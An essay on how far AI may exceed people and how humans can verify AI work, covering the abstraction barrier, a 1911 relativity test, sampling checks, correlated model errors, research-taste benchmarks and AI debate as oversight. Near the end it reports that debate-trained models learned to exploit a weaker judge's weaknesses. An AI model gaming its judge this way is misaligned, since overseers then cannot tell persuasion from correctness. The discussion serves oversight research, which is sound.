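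Small improvements near a bound can also matter, as with accuracy in long calculations. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* similarly argues that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate others.

A different objection to Chollet's point about tools is that people have to read even their own notes a few items at a time, because, as Bostrom notes, they can hold only about four or five items in working memory. A mind with a larger working memory might see at once a relationship that people can only work out by slow calculation. The many faint clues in a retinal photograph may form such a relationship.

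Noah Smith has some sympathy for Chollet's bound. A year earlier, he suggested that people may be near the maximum in judgement and communication, which would explain why Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics and only sensible about where to eat. But Smith thinks machines could achieve a great deal even if they never get much smarter than people.

Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss could explain the whole process, because each employee knows different small tricks and may not be aware of using some of them. An AI with sensors throughout a factory could collect such tricks and test improvements without being cleverer than any employee. This is a prediction, but it is a plausible way for memory and factory-wide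 observation to do what no individual mind can.

### Would more computing be enough?

Genewein and colleagues ask whether a human-level AI system could become superhuman just by getting more computing power. In theory it could, because a program that searched through every possible explanation and plan would eventually find the best ones, but such a search soon becomes infeasible, like trying every route through 30 cities.

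Developers build assumptions into AI systems, or let the systems learn them from data, so that the systems search only the more promising possibilities. This makes learning far more efficient, but if the assumptions rule out the right answer, the system will not find it even with more computing. Genewein and colleagues expect progress in individual systems to need new ideas as well as more computing. They also note that the gains from letting current models think for longer level off fairly quickly.

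Large groups of AI systems may be an exception. Even if every system stopped near human level, people could run millions of them, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that such a group would amount to superintelligence, although no single copy would be a genius. They leave open whether these groups could handle most research tasks or only those that are easy to split into parts.

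### The abstraction barrier

According to the *abstraction barrier* hypothesis, current AI systems cannot form fundamentally new concepts because they are trained mainly on material produced by people. If this is right, AI may exceed people only through speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, and treat it as an open question.

Lerchner's own paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), is about consciousness. He argues that a mind forms the concept "red" by having many experiences of red and keeping what they share. A program can group similar data without any experience, but he says the result is only a cluster of points in a mathematical space. In his view, a computer's symbols have meaning only because people decided which voltages count as 0 or 1 and what the symbols stand for. He concludes that no computation, however large, can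 produce experience.

Even if this is correct, it does not follow that computers must perform worse. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that Lerchner is arguing against the idea that AI systems could be conscious. As Lerchner points out, a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no sugar. But a computer simulating a mathematician would produce real proofs, because a proof consists of information and is valid whatever produced it.

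Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. People developed those concepts slowly, by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them. Current models got them from human writing, so their high test scores may reflect mastery of what people already know.

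The comparison is slightly unfair, because no person before Newton reached general relativity either. The theory took another 228 years, better telescopes and many experiments. A library from 1680 contains almost none of that evidence, so the model's failure might only reflect missing data. To test for a difference in ability, researchers would have to compare the model with people confined to the same library.

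Missing data is an obstacle for AI too. Genewein and colleagues note that a new concept in physics or biology is useful only if it predicts what happens, so AI would have to wait for experiments to test it.

AlphaZero is evidence against a barrier for AI in general. It learned chess without human games, and in a later experiment grandmasters learned some of its ideas. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses that experiment to argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. But AlphaZero learned by playing a game whose rules it knew exactly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such interactive learning may be how AI gets past the barrier, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence about models that learn mainly from text.

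### Can a model outgrow its training text?

In 2024 Körber and colleagues argued that human text limits a model's reasoning. They imagined a model trained on everything anyone had ever written, said or thought. It would know everything people know and might reason better than anyone who had ever lived, but not on a different scale. In the same way, they wrote, a perfect model of songbirds' language would have trouble explaining relativity.

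However, predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can use a simple program to multiply two 300-digit prime numbers and print the product, followed by the two primes. A model that could always predict the primes from the product would have solved a factoring problem that no one can solve today. Unlike recordings of birdsong, which contain hardly any physics, human writing also records measurements and experimental results, so it contains information about the world as well as about its authors.

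Training has also changed since Körber and colleagues wrote about models that learned mostly by predicting the next word. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use automatically generated tasks, have begun to use more computing than next-word prediction. When a program rewards a model for a correct proof, the model can learn from solutions that no person wrote.

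AI's mathematical work this year shows that training on human text does not limit it to results people have already reached. The work is weaker evidence about how well AI reasons, because a system that reasons no better than a good mathematician might solve a famous open problem if it had read everything and could make thousands of attempts.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using an unpublished proof that an AI system had found. They could give a group of specialists a year to work on the problem, along with the papers that the proof draws on, which would remove most of the AI's advantage in memory. If the specialists found a proof, speed and breadth would be enough to explain the AI's success. If several such groups failed on several problems, a difference in reasoning would become more likely.

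The proofs also provide little evidence about the abstraction barrier. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three levels of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, such as an unexpected move in Go. *Transformative* creativity produces a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including new proofs, mostly in the first two.

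That seems right for the results mathematicians understand best. The August theorem about the zeta function combined published work, though James Maynard thought it also contained a new idea. The Jacobian counterexample is remarkable, but it is made of ordinary polynomials. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify, because its use of theta lifts could be a clever combination of known tools or the start of a new theory. Levent Alpöge also contributed some of the ideas. One sign of a new concept would be mathematicians naming it and using it to solve unrelated problems, but that may take years to become clear.

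### Could an AI from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of transformative creativity. In a 2025 remark that Genewein and colleagues quote, he asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, the theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He said it clearly could not and that "there's still something missing". In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported a more precise version of the test, in which the model would learn only from what people knew in 1911.

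How much a model would have to discover to reach general relativity depends on the year its knowledge ends. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate with curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so a model with knowledge up to 1911 would have to take only the last steps, while one with knowledge up to 1900 would have to discover special relativity first.

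Explaining Mercury's orbit would not be enough to pass, because the model would have read the 43-arcsecond figure and could adjust a formula to fit it. A better test is how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein predicted 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, but the finished theory gives about 1.75 because it also accounts for the curvature of space. A model that derived the larger figure from sound equations would have gone beyond everything it had read.

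The examiners would also have to limit the number of attempts. If one answer in a million contained the right equations, someone with a modern textbook could pick it out, but a physicist in 1911 would have had a much harder time.

A team at the University of Zurich and elsewhere has already trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, on text written before fixed dates, the earliest of which is 1913. The models have four billion weights each and are meant for studying how people of the time saw the world, not for rediscovering physics. They learned from about 80 billion tokens, while Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as many.

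So little text would make a failure hard to interpret, since a small model trained on modern writing might also fail at the physics. A success could be misleading if the training text contained the answer in a later preface or a wrongly dated book.

A second model could help interpret a failure. It would learn from the same old texts plus a short explanation of curved space and time, and both models would try to calculate the bending of starlight. If both failed, they were probably too weak for the test to show whether a model can come up with new concepts. If only the model with the explanation succeeded, the other most likely failed because it could not come up with the concept itself.

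## How people check work they could not have done

Anyone marking the 1911 test could compare the model's equations with a modern textbook. Open questions have no textbook answer, so how people check an AI's work on them depends on the kind of advantage the AI has. They can redo part of the work if the AI only did it faster than people could, but they need other evidence if nobody could have done it.

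### Redoing a sample

Suppose an AI system has decided a million insurance claims, and a clerk needs ten minutes to decide one. Redoing them all would take the clerk about 83 years of full-time work, but redoing 300 would take 50 hours. If the clerk picks those 300 at random and finds no mistakes, how many mistakes could the rest contain?

If the system gets a share *p* of the claims wrong, the chance of finding no mistake among 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is about 5 percent for an error rate of 1 percent, and lower for higher rates. The clerk can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. When a check finds no mistakes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

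| Claims checked, none wrong | Error rate probably below | Mistakes that could remain | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 2.5 years |

Ten thousand wrong decisions may be acceptable if customers complain and the insurer corrects them. But suppose only 20 of the million decisions are wrong, and each ruins somebody. A random sample of 300 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including one of the 20. To have a 95 percent chance of catching one, the clerk would need to redo about 139,000 claims, which would take nearly 12 years. Checking some claims first, such as the largest, would help if the insurer knows where the ruinous mistakes are likely to be.

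Some work also fails completely if one part fails. Checking 300 random lines of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give almost no evidence of whether the proof is valid, so it mattered that a proof assistant could check every line.

Sampling also assumes that the checker is right. If a clerk notices only half of all mistakes, the clerk's check shows only that the error rate is below about 2 percent. The problem is much worse when the AI's advantage is qualitative. The radiologists who reread the early scans in the REDMOD study found only about half as many hidden cancers as REDMOD did, so a hospital that had relied on them to check REDMOD's warnings would have rejected nearly half of the correct ones, and possibly more.

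### How microscopes earned trust

Microscopists had the same difficulty, because nobody could use the naked eye to check what a lens showed. In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, and complained that people who observe in poor conditions each see in their own way. He had a point, because microscopists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether the globules they saw were part of living tissue or, as was in fact the case, artefacts of the instrument.

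The philosopher Ian Hacking explained this change in a 1981 article, *Do We See Through a Microscope?*, and in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. One of his examples comes from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope showed small dark dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope. The letters let him find the same part of the same platelet in both pictures. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong.

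An electron microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen gives off. These processes have almost nothing in common, so Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. People could therefore conclude that the dots were real without knowing what they were.

The grid provides a second argument, because people made it and so know what they ought to see. Its makers draw it in ink at a large size, letters included, then shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Anyone can then look at the tiny grid through a dozen kinds of microscope and see the letters the makers drew.

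Neither check requires much understanding of how the instrument works. Physicists first thought that one type of microscope showed the shadows of molecules, and later concluded that it showed a diffraction pattern. Users kept trusting the pictures, and Hacking thinks they were right to. This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on a trained model whose workings nobody can explain.

*Experience generalized* objects that Hacking used the wrong standard when he asked whether people *see* through a microscope. It argues that an observation has authority because an unbroken physical connection leads from the object to the result, whether or not an eye is involved. By this standard, a network that reads a retinal photograph is a little like a microscope, since light from that particular eye produced its input. AlphaFold has no such connection to the molecule whose shape it predicts, because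 it works from the protein's sequence and what it learned from other proteins. Somebody has to measure the molecule to supply that connection.

### Agreement between systems that learned the same things

Hacking's first argument applies to AI only if the systems that agree are as different from each other as his two microscopes. Language models from different companies are much more similar, because they were trained on much of the same text, often by similar methods.

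Suppose two systems each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both are wrong on 1 percent, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each system's errors come from the same false statements in their training text. When the two agree, they are wrong about 6 percent of the time. If a third system trained on the same text also agrees, the error rate is still about 6 percent, though three matching answers look more convincing than two.

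A physical measurement is a more independent check on a model than another model is, but it may still share some of the model's errors. AlphaFold was trained mostly on protein structures measured in crystals, so if crystals distort a protein's shape, a prediction and a new crystal measurement could agree and both be wrong about the protein in a living cell. Measuring the protein in solution would test for such distortion.

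### Known answers and sealed predictions

People can often start from an answer and build a problem too hard for them to solve. For instance, they can multiply two 300-digit primes and give an AI system only the product. If the system returned the primes, one multiplication would confirm the answer.

Programmers can estimate how many flaws an AI system has missed in a program by planting flaws before the system checks it. If the system finds 80 of 100 planted flaws and 40 others, it probably finds about 80% of flaws, so the program had roughly 50 real ones and about 10 remain. This assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so the method is little help with kinds that only the system can recognise.

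When nobody knows the answer yet, a system can submit its prediction before anyone measures the result, as AlphaFold did in the 2020 protein-structure contest. This can test even a purely qualitative advantage, because people can compare the prediction with the measurement without being able to make such predictions themselves. But the proteins in such a contest are not a random sample, since they include only those that laboratories can purify and measure. Good predictions for these proteins are weaker evidence about the rest.

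After enough successes, people stop checking every case and rely on the track record. Scientists already do this with each other, using a colleague's credibility as a stand-in for the reliability of each report. Allchin (1999) describes this in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, which extends Hacking's account of instruments to colleagues.

A system's record can mislead when the next task is of a different kind. KataGo's results against strong players did not reveal that it would lose to a trick a novice can defend against. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on physics problems with definite answers is weak evidence that it can tell a promising research project from a dull one.

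### Which proposal is better?

No instrument measures the quality of a research proposal, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert opinion in *TASTE* to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements in which a researcher was highly confident.

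The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. A model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent on a test this small, so Fable 5 was only just better than guessing. No other model was clearly better than guessing.

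Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, did no better, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. A score that low could be bad luck, but some of the models' errors are systematic. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told both people and models to pay little attention to how well it did so. The models paid more attention to this than instructed. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been wrong on most of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' scores on those 18 by 17 percentage points.

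A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a good reasoning model should get at least as much from its thinking time as from a staged discussion, but conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion.

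TASTE can show that a model has not caught up with experienced researchers, but not that it has overtaken them. The test's right answers are those researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

One way around this is to compare the work with what happens later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the researchers' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. But this comparison measures how well models predict what researchers will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

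### Better than experts when experiments keep score

Models look much stronger at research when experiments determine what worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

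In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in other models, and measured the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

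These tasks differ from TASTE in more than the scoring, because an agent that can run experiments can recover from a poor first idea, whereas a model in TASTE gets one chance to choose between two plans. Still, people face the same difference in scoring in practice. They can hand over a problem that has a reliable score and look at the result, but to hand over the choice of problems, they have to trust a judgement they cannot score.

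### Can AI help people judge AI?

Since 2018 researchers have studied *debate* as a way for people to judge answers they could not have found. Two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Each copy has a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge does not have to find them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

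*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the people.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. People chose the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards.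 With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. Somebody who starts below 50 percent can improve just by becoming confused and guessing, which would account for about half of the gain. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each group. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on confident ones, raised the figure to 65.3 percent, but letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

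Carro and colleagues found that debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this drop could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

They also had panels of AI judges discuss the debate, after telling some members of each panel to begin with a false belief. The results are some of the most direct evidence about shared errors. In panels of seven copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personas, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58 to 64 percent, but did not help the panels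 of copies. Going from three judges to seven made no clear difference to either kind of panel.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, including debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four games worked less often as the system under examination grew stronger. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. Whether people keep up therefore depends partly on whether a model's criticism improves faster than its mistakes become harder to spot.

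### When nobody can keep score

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much various frictions will slow AI progress. Poor checking could be one such friction, because improvement may stall in areas where no one can score the results.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a developer repeatedly chooses between two new versions of a system, one a step better than the current one and the other a step worse. A judge who picks the better version 77 percent of the time moves the system forward 54 steps in 100 rounds (77 forward and 23 back). A judge who is right 60 percent of the time moves it forward 20 steps. At 50 percent the system makes no net progress, and below that it gets worse. If the judge finds better systems harder to tell apart, progress slows as the system improves and eventually stops, even if far better systems are possible.

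Adding more judges can make up for each one's poor accuracy, but only if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of 101 independent judges, each right 60 percent of the time, would be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge. AI judges are cheap enough to use in such numbers, but they may still make the same mistakes. RAND found that its best AI grader for open-ended answers did as well as a small group of non-experts and cost several orders of magnitude less.

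Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wells and others trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In mathematics, someone can notice this by looking up the answer. On a question with no known answer, the judge could not tell whether a system had become more persuasive or more often right.

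The stall might not happen if skill at tasks with a score carries over to tasks without one. The creator of TASTE who replied on LessWrong is unsure that it will, and suspects models would already be much stronger if improvement on one hard-to-check task transferred easily to others. The two research tests give this doubt some support. The leading models' advantage in computing efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while models released over much of the same period stayed close to chance on TASTE.

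That comparison is rough. TasteVal's final scores, as opposed to its measure of efficiency, show no sudden acceleration. And TASTE has only 92 pairs, so an improvement from 50 to 57 percent could not be distinguished from luck.
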